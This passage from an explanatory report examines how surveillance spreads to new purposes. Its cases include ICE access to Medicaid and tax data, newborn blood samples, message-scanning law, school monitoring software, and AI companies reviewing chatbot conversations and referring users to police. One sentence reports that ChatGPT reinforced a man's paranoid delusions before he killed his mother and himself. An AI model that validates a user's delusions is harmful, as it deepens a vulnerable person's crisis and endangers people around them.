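ICE was supposed to delete the January file but had already passed it to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). CMS then accidentally sent the file to ICE again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy, searched more widely the next day and found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official told the court the agency could not easily promise it had found every version. Palantir said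 it had purged the data on the government's instructions.

The government said nobody had used the resent file for law enforcement, and no evidence has emerged that the January file led to an arrest. ELITE could also have drawn on Medicaid data from other states or from earlier transfers, so the reports about it don't contradict the government's account. Still, the judge could forbid a transfer but not reliably reverse one, because he had to rely on the agencies to tell him what they had sent and to find the copies.

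The government meanwhile asked for data on a broader group that could include every non-citizen without permanent status. On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled out access to data about people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about including people with temporary protection from deportation, such as those who arrived as children and qualified for the DACA programme. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he ordered the two sides to agree on the injunction's scope, so that hearing did not fully settle who was protected.

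The injunction is temporary and applies only to data from the 22 states. CMS can share data from the other 28 under its own broader policy.

### Why the tax law was stronger

The same administration also wanted addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential unless a listed exception applies. Congress imposed strict conditions on sharing this information with other agencies after the Watergate scandal revealed abuses of tax records under President Nixon.

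One exception helps agencies investigate crimes other than tax offences, but the agency asking must supply the taxpayer's address. An agency that doesn't know where someone lives can't meet this condition, so the exception is a poor way to find people. ICE wanted the IRS to provide the addresses, and asked about as many as 1.28 million people. The IRS began processing the requests in July 2025.

Raymond (2026) explains in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* how the IRS got around the condition. It accepted a request if the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a US postal code, even if no such code existed. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy in November.

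A federal appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026 in a unanimous decision (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Judge Cornelia Pillard called the missing addresses the most egregious of several violations and objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". When the administration complained that the block hindered law enforcement, she answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* describes the finding as a likely violation, since the case was still at a preliminary stage.

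The two agencies wanted addresses for the same purpose, but the judges applied different laws. Medicaid's privacy rules had exceptions for law enforcement, and the immigration statute required CMS to hand over addresses. Section 6103 of the tax code banned disclosure by default, so the government had to show that it met every condition of an exception, and a request with a made-up postal code didn't.

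The tax law did not prevent the first 47,289 disclosures, even though an employee who wilfully discloses tax information without authority can face five years in prison. The threat of prison probably deters a clerk acting alone more than staff following an official procedure, who have reason to believe they are complying with the law. ICE received less than 4% of the records it requested, but that may be partly because of failed matches rather than caution at the IRS.

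### What governments hope to gain

Chhabria accepted that ICE had a legitimate interest in the Medicaid data. Congress had made unlawful residence grounds for deportation, and ICE has to find people before it can deport them. ICE's lawyers also argued that immigrants must usually report their addresses to Homeland Security anyway, so ICE was asking only for information it was already entitled to have. Accurate addresses might also reduce the number of visits to the wrong home.

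This is a good argument for the government's authority to enforce immigration law, but it leaves out why the health service has better addresses than Homeland Security. Patients gave their addresses in return for care, after officials told them that immigration authorities would not use the information. The entitlement also can't justify sending data about citizens to ICE.

Another argument for sharing health data is fraud control. In an August 2025 letter, *State Obligations for Verifying Citizenship and Immigration Status*, CMS reminded states that federal Medicaid money could not pay for full benefits for people without a satisfactory immigration status. According to HIPAA Journal, the government thinks sharing data with ICE would also help stop such payments. The public has a real interest in stopping them, and Medicaid has to check some personal data to protect its budget.

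But such a check requires information to move in the opposite direction. Homeland Security tells the health programme whether an applicant has a qualifying status, and the programme approves or rejects the claim. ICE doesn't need the person's home address for this. If an audit found a suspicious claim, investigators could ask for that patient's record without getting millions of others. Preventing fraud is therefore a much better reason to link the databases for eligibility checks than to send ICE the data it received from CMS.

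### Patients who stay away

Some patients may delay or avoid treatment if they fear that a clinic's records will reach immigration officers. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 51% of immigrant adults were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. That autumn, KFF found that 14% of immigrants, and 48% of those who were probably undocumented, said they had avoided medical care since January because of concerns about immigration status.

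These figures do not measure the effect of the Medicaid transfers, because the period they cover began five months before the first known transfer, and many people were also afraid of arrest on the way to a clinic. People may misremember or exaggerate what they avoided.

Better evidence of cause and effect comes from an earlier linkage programme, Secure Communities, which sent the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could compare them before and after they joined. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to use food assistance and sign up for health insurance, even though citizens could not be deported. Many probably feared for relatives. Linking health records may have a larger or smaller effect than linking police fingerprints, but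 the study shows that people outside the target group can also stay away from public services.

Data sharing can also strain clinics' finances. WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* describes the Venice Family Clinic in Los Angeles, where 80% of the 45,000 patients rely on Medicaid. The clinic had frozen hiring in case patients dropped their coverage but still needed care. A lawyer in the report said people already enrolled may gain little by leaving, because the government probably has their details. That is sound advice for an individual, but it means patients who trusted the old promise can no longer protect their information by leaving.

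Health workers are not sure what to tell patients. KFF Health News asked more than a dozen hospitals and hospital associations in areas ICE had targeted whether they had changed their disclosure policies, and many declined to comment. States have somewhat more control, because those that cover immigrants with only their own money don't have to report that part of the programme to CMS, according to KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families' Fears*. They can therefore keep those records out of any data CMS shares.

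### Blood samples from newborn babies

Hospitals in many countries prick newborns' heels and test the blood for rare diseases that doctors can treat if they find them early. Some laboratories keep the dried blood for years to check results or do research. A stored sample can later reveal much more than anyone expected when it was taken.

Sweden has kept samples from nearly every baby born since 1975, about a decade before forensic DNA profiling existed. In September 2003 a man stabbed the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, to death. The police obtained their suspect's newborn sample from the national collection and compared it with DNA from the investigation. A law that took effect that January limited the use of such samples to purposes such as care and research, but the police relied on their general powers to gather evidence.

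A year later a tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed more than 500 Swedes, and the authorities again wanted the samples, this time to identify bodies. Parliament passed a temporary law to allow it. Both uses had obvious benefits, but legislators openly approved only the second.

New Jersey police were investigating a 1996 sexual assault, and genealogical research had narrowed the suspects to a few male relatives. The police used a subpoena instead of a warrant to get the newborn blood sample of one suspect's child from the state laboratory. The child's DNA pointed to the father, and the police used this to get a warrant for a sample of his DNA.

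This case linked people through a family relationship. The father had never given the laboratory any blood, and the child was not a suspect, so a rule that protected only people under investigation would not have covered the child's sample. A lawsuit by the state's public defenders made the case public in 2022.

New Jersey had kept the samples for 23 years. After parents brought another lawsuit, the state announced in 2024 that it would keep most of them for only two years. Under that limit, the laboratory would have destroyed this child's sample before the police asked for it. A short retention period does not require anyone to judge whether a crime is serious enough to justify access, and it also protects relatives who are not named in any record.

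### Australia's court order rule

Australia tightened access to its national health records before the police had used them. My Health Record is an online system that combines prescriptions, test results and summaries of hospital stays. In 2017 the government announced that it would create a record for everyone who did not opt out, and the opt-out period began in 2018. Critics noticed that the law allowed the agency in charge to give data to the police without a court order if it reasonably believed this was necessary to investigate a crime. It could also do so to protect public revenue, which might have included checks for tax or benefit fraud.

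The agency replied that its policy was to insist on a court order and that it had never released a record to the police. But a later director could have changed the policy, and the system would soon grow from about 6 million people to most of the population. In November 2018 parliament made the court order a legal requirement. It also gave people the right to delete their records permanently. Previously, the agency would have kept a cancelled record for decades.

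Investigators can still get the records if a judge grants access, but the agency that holds the data no longer makes that decision. In England, the agency holding the data had sided with the Home Office. By the time the opt-out period ended in January 2019, about 2.5 million people, roughly one in ten, had chosen not to have a record.

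## Scanning software: when new categories are added to a detector

Scanning software checks everyone's messages, photos or web requests for a type of content and picks out the people who have it, whereas the Home Office and ICE searched health databases for people they already had some reason to look for. Companies built much of this software to find images of child sexual abuse, a purpose few people oppose. But once it is running, the operator can make it look for something else by changing a list or a setting, without collecting new data.

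### Matching a list and judging new material

Companies use hash matching to find known images of child abuse. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Child protection organisations keep databases of hashes for images that their staff have confirmed as abuse. A company computes the hash of each picture its users send and checks it against the database. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use a kind that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Hash matching makes few mistakes, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported before.

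A classifier sorts content into categories, including new material. After developers train it on examples, it scores how likely each message or image is to belong to a category. The operator chooses the score above which the software flags content. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent people. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), companies that scan private messages in the European Union may use hashes for images and videos and classifiers for text.

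The managers of a hash database add a category by adding more hashes. The matching software needs no changes because it has no information about what the pictures show. Someone who inspects the list can't tell what they show either, since nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, and the hash of a protest leaflet looks much like the hash of an abuse image. Adding a category to a classifier used to take more work because developers had to collect and label many examples. Now an operator, such as an AI company checking chatbot conversations, can give a language model a written description of what to flag. With either method, the operator already has the expensive parts of the system, such as access to everyone's content and staff to handle the reports.

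### From child abuse to film piracy, and from laundering to terrorism

In 2004 BT, a large British internet provider, introduced the Cleanfeed system to block web pages with child abuse images. In July 2011 six film companies persuaded the High Court to order BT to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) called the judgment ground-breaking. The final order, issued that October, applied to customers whose connections already ran through Cleanfeed. *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2* (MarkJ, 2011) reported that BT had 14 days to comply and had to pay for the work itself, and that the order also covered any other addresses the site's operators might use.

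BT had objected that the order would amount to general monitoring of its customers, which European law prohibited, and would violate freedom of expression. The judge rejected both arguments and did not find the order disproportionate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. He would probably have found it harder to reach that conclusion if BT had first needed to build a blocking system. In 2014 the same judge extended blocking to sites that sold counterfeit luxury goods. Lawyers argued about these extensions in open court, so they fit Koops's definition of function creep poorly, but the child abuse filter still made the first one easier to order.

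In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos, modelled on the databases used to detect child abuse images. It mostly covered groups on a United Nations list, such as Islamic State, until 2021, when the industry body running it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and material from far-right groups. Terrorist content is as easy to match as child abuse images but harder to define, because governments disagree about which groups are terrorists and a news report may contain the same clip as a propaganda video.

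Since 1970, the Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to record customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts, to help investigators detect money laundering. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974. According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), it did so partly because the law covered specific categories of transactions and did not give the government direct access to the records without legal process.

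Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added protection against international terrorism to the official purposes of the bank reports. It also created a way for investigators to ask banks across the country whether they held accounts for named suspects. But a system designed to detect money laundering isn't necessarily good at detecting terrorists, who may need only modest sums from legal sources. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the hijackers' transactions had looked ordinary and that no bank had failed to report something it should have.

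The reporting duty also grew without anyone deciding to extend it. The Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in the early 1970s and had not raised it fifty years later. By then, inflation had cut the value of $10,000 to about a seventh, so banks had to report many transactions whose equivalents in the 1970s would have fallen below the threshold.

American law requires online companies to report any child abuse images they find, but not to look for them. Appeals courts have accepted this arrangement because, as one of them put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The distinction offers limited protection against new categories, because Congress could add a category to the reporting duty without ordering anyone to scan, and companies that already scanned for it would then have to report what they found. De Mello Barreto points out that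 some might stop looking. He suggests that any law on monitoring AI misuse could bar the police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if it revealed other crimes.

### How a rare crime produces a million false alarms

Suppose a service has one billion users, and one in a million of them is planning violence. A classifier checks each user once. It detects 90% of the people planning violence and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then look at every flag, and they recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms.

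| | Planning violence | Innocent | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Still flagged after review | 810 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but there are so many innocent people that nearly everyone it flags is innocent. If the company sent those flags straight to the police, officers would investigate about 1,100 people for each one who was planning violence.

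Human review makes the flags far more useful, but reviewers have to read the private messages of about a million innocent people. The 10,000 innocent people still flagged after review might then have to explain themselves to the police. Reviewers also dismiss 90 real cases, and the classifier had already missed 100, so 190 of the 1,000 people planning violence go undetected. At five minutes a flag, the review would take about 50 people a year, which a company with a billion users could easily afford.

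The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers confirm only 1% of the false alarms. A reviewer who sees only the sentence that triggered the classifier may misread it in the same way. Showing reviewers the whole conversation will reduce mistakes but intrude further on users' privacy. The result also depends on applying the 0.1% error rate to each user. If it applied to each message instead, and everyone sent 20 messages a day, the classifier would raise 20 million false alarms daily.

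Each new category brings its own false alarms. Ten unrelated categories, each with a 0.1% error rate, would flag nearly ten million innocent people. An operator deciding whether to add another category would see little added downside, because most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly flags.

Errors of this kind are central to the European debate about scanning messages. In September 2025 more than 500 researchers warned that even the best detectors would make unacceptably many mistakes across hundreds of millions of users, according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, a reply to an earlier letter, objects that critics had predicted the same about PhotoDNA and that the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized". PhotoDNA's record is a good argument for matching known images, but we can infer little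 from it about classifiers, which must interpret new pictures or judge whether a sentence is a joke.

### Monitoring software in American schools

Many American schools already scan what students write and have people review flagged text. Nearly half of American school students may be under some kind of digital surveillance, according to an estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges*. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts.

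*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle works. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school devices at any hour, and on personal devices if they log in to a school account. It looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence, and sends screenshots to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious. If a student seems to be in immediate danger and nobody at the school answers the phone, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

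Schools in Vancouver, Washington, received alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, or about 10% of enrolment. At one arts school, the alerts involved about one student in four. Some alerts concerned real distress, while others came from short stories or an essay about consent. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. According to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, school officials considered almost two thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Gaggle also flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

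The Lawrence alerts were right much more often than those in the example with a billion users, probably because unhappy teenagers are far more common than people planning violence. But errors were more frequent than a school might expect from Gaggle, whose staff reviewed the flags before the school saw them. The reviewers knew much less than the school did about the students and their homework.

A false or exaggerated alarm can have serious consequences. In a school chat in August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had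 not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A legislature can turn a school's early-warning system into a source of police referrals without changing the software. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations of children. Lurye does not report how many of those children were in real danger.

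The software seems to have helped some students. Officials in Lawrence said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In another district, a student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately used the monitored account to ask staff for help. But schools told Bryan and Lurye that they did not measure how well the software worked, and there was no independent research showing that it reduced suicide or violence. In 2023, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

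The software may still save lives. Suicide is rare enough in a single district that a real reduction would be hard to detect. A study could compare many districts before and after they bought the software, as Alsan and Yang did with counties that joined Secure Communities. It should also compare the software with other uses of the money. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor, and alerts are of limited use without counsellors to respond to them.

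The harms to privacy are easier to document. Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents but kept using Gaggle. In at least six of the screenshots, the monitoring may have revealed to school officials that a student was gay or transgender. A student in Oklahoma became afraid to search for information about her period. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

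### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compare each photo with a list of hashes of known images. The phone's owner would not see the results, and Apple could not see them or open the matching photos until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then review those photos before reporting anyone. Apple estimated that this threshold would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. It also planned to include a hash only if child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, so that no single government could add its own.

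Critics mainly objected that once every iPhone could search for forbidden pictures, governments would demand that Apple add more categories to the list, such as political or religious material. Apple promised to refuse, but it has to obey the law in the countries where it sells phones, and after the launch it could no longer have said that the scanning was technically impossible. The agreement between organisations in two countries would have protected the list against one government acting alone, but it would have been less useful against several governments with the same demand, or if Apple changed its own rules.

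Scanning on the phone gets around end-to-end encryption, because the software reads a message or photo before the phone encrypts it. Encryption would no longer guarantee that only the sender and recipient can examine the content. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that such scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device.

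Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. The next year it adopted its critics' argument, telling a child safety campaign that scanning for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance. No government had been able to test Apple's promise, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. Dropping the plan also meant that Apple would not find the known abuse images the system was designed to detect. Apple made 267 reports of suspected child abuse material in 2023, while Google made more than a million.

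Apple kept a milder feature, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures on their phones. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, Tsai (2025) wondered whether the feature would satisfy the scanning law the European Union was then negotiating.

### The European Union's message-scanning law

The EU had still not agreed on that law by early December 2026, more than four years after the European Commission proposed it. Opponents call it Chat Control. The original proposal would have included scanning encrypted messages for child abuse. Temporary rules allow companies to scan unencrypted messages if they choose. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as doing so.

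The first temporary rules date from 2021. They lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU reinstated them until 3 April 2028, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026). They exempt companies from the usual duty to keep messages confidential for the "sole purpose" of detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse. A company that also searched private messages for terrorist propaganda would fall outside the exemption. The rules exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any newly detected image or suspected grooming (an adult's approach to a child for sexual abuse) before the company reports it. Companies must delete the data they store about a suspected case within 12 months.

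These limits make it legally difficult to add a category that would be technically easy. But governments are already arguing about how far scanning for child abuse should go. At least nine countries want companies to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others want to leave out grooming, and some want known images only. The best reason to look for new images is that one may show a child whom the police can still rescue. Hashes can't find new images, so this is also a reason to accept classifiers despite their errors.

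TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* reports that lawmakers already extended the draft Chat Control law in November 2025 to cover text as well as links, pictures and videos. Italy's government worried at the time that the scanning tool might later be extended to other crimes, according to a leaked memo described by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

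The Parliament wants much narrower scanning, with companies searching only for known material and only among specific users, with a judge's approval. That would also improve the odds in the base-rate calculation, because a group of suspects contains a much higher share of offenders than the whole population. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of everyone permanent. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree on private chats at their sixth round of talks in late September.

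The negotiators had at least provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which was chairing the Council, proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on the user's own device, according to Reuter. Ambassadors from the member states met the next day, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will still apply until April 2028.

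## AI conversations: from misuse detection to police referral

AI companies also scan what people write to their chatbots, partly to find users who may be planning violence. They usually close the account, and sometimes they make a police referral, reporting the user to law enforcement on their own initiative. American law requires them to report child abuse images, but they have mostly written their own rules for deciding which threats of violence to report.

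In August 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post about users in distress. OpenAI explained that a small team reviews conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and may refer an "imminent threat of serious physical harm" to the police. It did not refer people who might harm themselves, because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Al-Sibai, a writer for the technology site Futurism, reported that people were incensed to learn that OpenAI scanned their conversations and might call the police.

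Some cases don't fit a rule that divides users by whom they might hurt. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. A reviewer who read his chats beforehand might have judged him to be in a mental health crisis or a danger to his mother, and OpenAI's policy called for opposite responses to those two judgments.

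### From a flagged message to a police report

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how someone could get a rifle into a school. Software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it. If the question is for a thriller the user is writing, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If the user seems to mean it, OpenAI closes the account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI also decides whether the case is serious enough to refer to the police.

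Mistakes do more harm to the user at each step. If the software wrongly flags a private conversation, a stranger reads it, usually without the user finding out. A user who is wrongly banned loses their account but can appeal. If OpenAI wrongly refers a user to the police, officers can come to the user's home, and appealing to OpenAI cannot retrieve the conversation from the police.

Most cases end with the ban. That keeps ChatGPT from helping with a crime, but it does little to protect possible victims, because the user can still carry out the plan and nobody else knows about it.

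### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school, and then shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, said that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer the user to the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

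After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its existing system for catching returning banned users had missed. The company gave the second account to the police.

A referral might have prevented the shooting. Police can check things that a company can't, such as earlier calls to the same address or guns in the house, and these may make a vague threat look much more serious. But officers might also have spoken to her and found no grounds to do more. No one outside OpenAI knows how many of the similar accounts its reviewers looked at that summer belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A lower threshold for referral would mostly have affected those people, for the same reason that a scan for a rare crime mostly flags innocent people.

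### A lower threshold, already in force

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible", because a user may never discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence" with ChatGPT. If the user with the rifle had named his own school but no date, he might previously have lost only his account. Reviewers can now refer him anyway if they think violence may be imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

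These criteria were already in use when the letter was written. OpenAI had started to revise them with mental health and law enforcement experts "several months" earlier. The letter's new promises were more modest. OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at recognising banned users who returned, point people in distress to local services, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags violence.

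This is a safeguard rollback like the one Naarttijärvi described in Sweden, where the security service's threshold was also lowered because evidence of planned crimes was scarce. The reasoning is sound in both cases, since few people explain a whole plan before carrying it out. But Sweden's parliament had to pass a law to lower the threshold, while OpenAI could change its criteria internally and tell a government later.

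Catching banned users who return also requires more surveillance. To recognise a banned person who signs up with a new email address, a company has to compare accounts, for example by device, payment card or writing style. O'Leary did not describe the method, but any method that works will link accounts that their owners may have meant to keep separate, including accounts of people OpenAI banned by mistake.

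### Other people who want the conversations

A record that a company keeps for safety review can also be evidence. In 2025, American agents investigating a child abuse website got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from prompts that a suspect had mentioned to an undercover agent. The prompts were harmless; one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. No classifier had flagged them, and OpenAI had not referred the user to the police. The agents used an existing power to demand records, as the Singapore police could with TraceTogether from its launch.

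After the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, several victims and families sued OpenAI. In July, British Columbia hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). Witnesses to the shooting brought another 30 lawsuits around the start of September (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. On 21 September, the province announced its own suit in California. It accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT (Blake, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*).

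The province also wants to read the chats. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Later that week, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

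British Columbia's privacy commissioner is in a separate dispute with OpenAI. In February the commissioner's office asked the company about its policies and its applications' "specific interactions" with the shooter, but OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the office is mainly investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence someone's behaviour.

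The police, the province, the families and a privacy regulator therefore have four different reasons to want the same conversations. Their requests don't fit Koops's definition of function creep well, because everyone is asking openly and courts can refuse. The shooter is dead, and the public has an obvious interest in finding out what ChatGPT wrote to her. But the requests mean a company can't promise users that only its safety team will read a flagged chat.

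OpenAI's resistance is hard to interpret because the company could be trying to protect its users' privacy or to keep damaging evidence out of court. Amazon also resisted handing over data from an Echo speaker in a murder investigation, but unlike OpenAI, it was not a defendant.

### Teenagers, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI had said that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, but it soon announced an exception for minors. Parents in California had just sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and these later included alerts to parents when reviewers believed that a teenager was in serious danger. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the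 parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent.

A detector built to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress can now lead to a phone call to a family or the police. Many parents would want to be called, but a teenager who is afraid of a parent has a reason to tell the chatbot less, just as some students shared less when they learned what their schools' software could report.

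To apply such a rule, a company needs to know which users are under 18. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as how long an account had existed and what times of day its owner was active. Adults misclassified as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. If 500 million adults used a service and the software misclassified 1% of them, five million would have to choose between a restricted account and handing over a picture of their face.

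Age detection comes closer to function creep than the alerts do, although OpenAI announced it and most people accept its purpose of protecting children. It takes activity records that the service needs to run and uses them to infer a personal fact about every user, most of whom are adults. The same records could support guesses about illness or unemployment without any new data. The checks also attach a face or a legal name to accounts that may have had only an email address, which makes any later referral or warrant more useful to the police.

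In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering letting adults choose a trusted contact in advance, whom ChatGPT could alert in a severe case. Its safety policy also lets the company contact other people in some sensitive cases. A trusted contact has advantages over a police referral because the user agrees beforehand and can choose, for example, a sister instead of an armed officer. But the alert still depends on scanning conversations, and a choice someone made while well may not suit them in a crisis, particularly if the contact is a partner they have since come to fear.

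### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software must have made, or at least prepared, most of the decisions. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The share of all bans that were mistakes could be lower, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, or higher, because many people with a good case may have opened an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

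The ban count is a poor measure of surveillance. It includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it, and Anthropic could detect some of these violations without looking at any conversations. One spammer can also account for thousands of bans. But a company whose staff read a million private chats and banned nobody would report a count of zero. A rise from one half-year to the next could come from more users, stricter rules, better software or one persistent fraudster.

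The child safety figures are more informative because they count reports to an outside body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the half-year. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, a classifier for new images produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. The classifier's share, about 13%, is worth watching because classifiers make more errors than hash matching.

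Anthropic reports government requests for data separately, but it does not report how many users it has referred to the police over threats of violence. To judge how far misuse detection has turned into police work, an outsider would need that number, the number of conversations staff read, and some record of what the police found when they followed up. Knowing how long the company keeps flagged conversations would also help.

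### Whether companies should have to report threats

Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI* reports that two experts on AI policy called for a legal framework for reporting credible threats soon after the shooting. The best argument for a legal duty is that OpenAI changed its mind about the same account. It judged that the account didn't warrant referral in June 2025 but did by the following February, and its competitors may have used different thresholds. A company also has its own interests to protect. It risks bad publicity over privacy if it refers a user before a tragedy, and could be sued after one over any chat it didn't refer. A legislature could set one threshold for every company and penalize careless reports as well as failures to report.

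Supporters can also point out that therapists already have such duties. The leading American case began in 1969, when a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case does not directly support a duty to call the police, because the psychologist had already called them.

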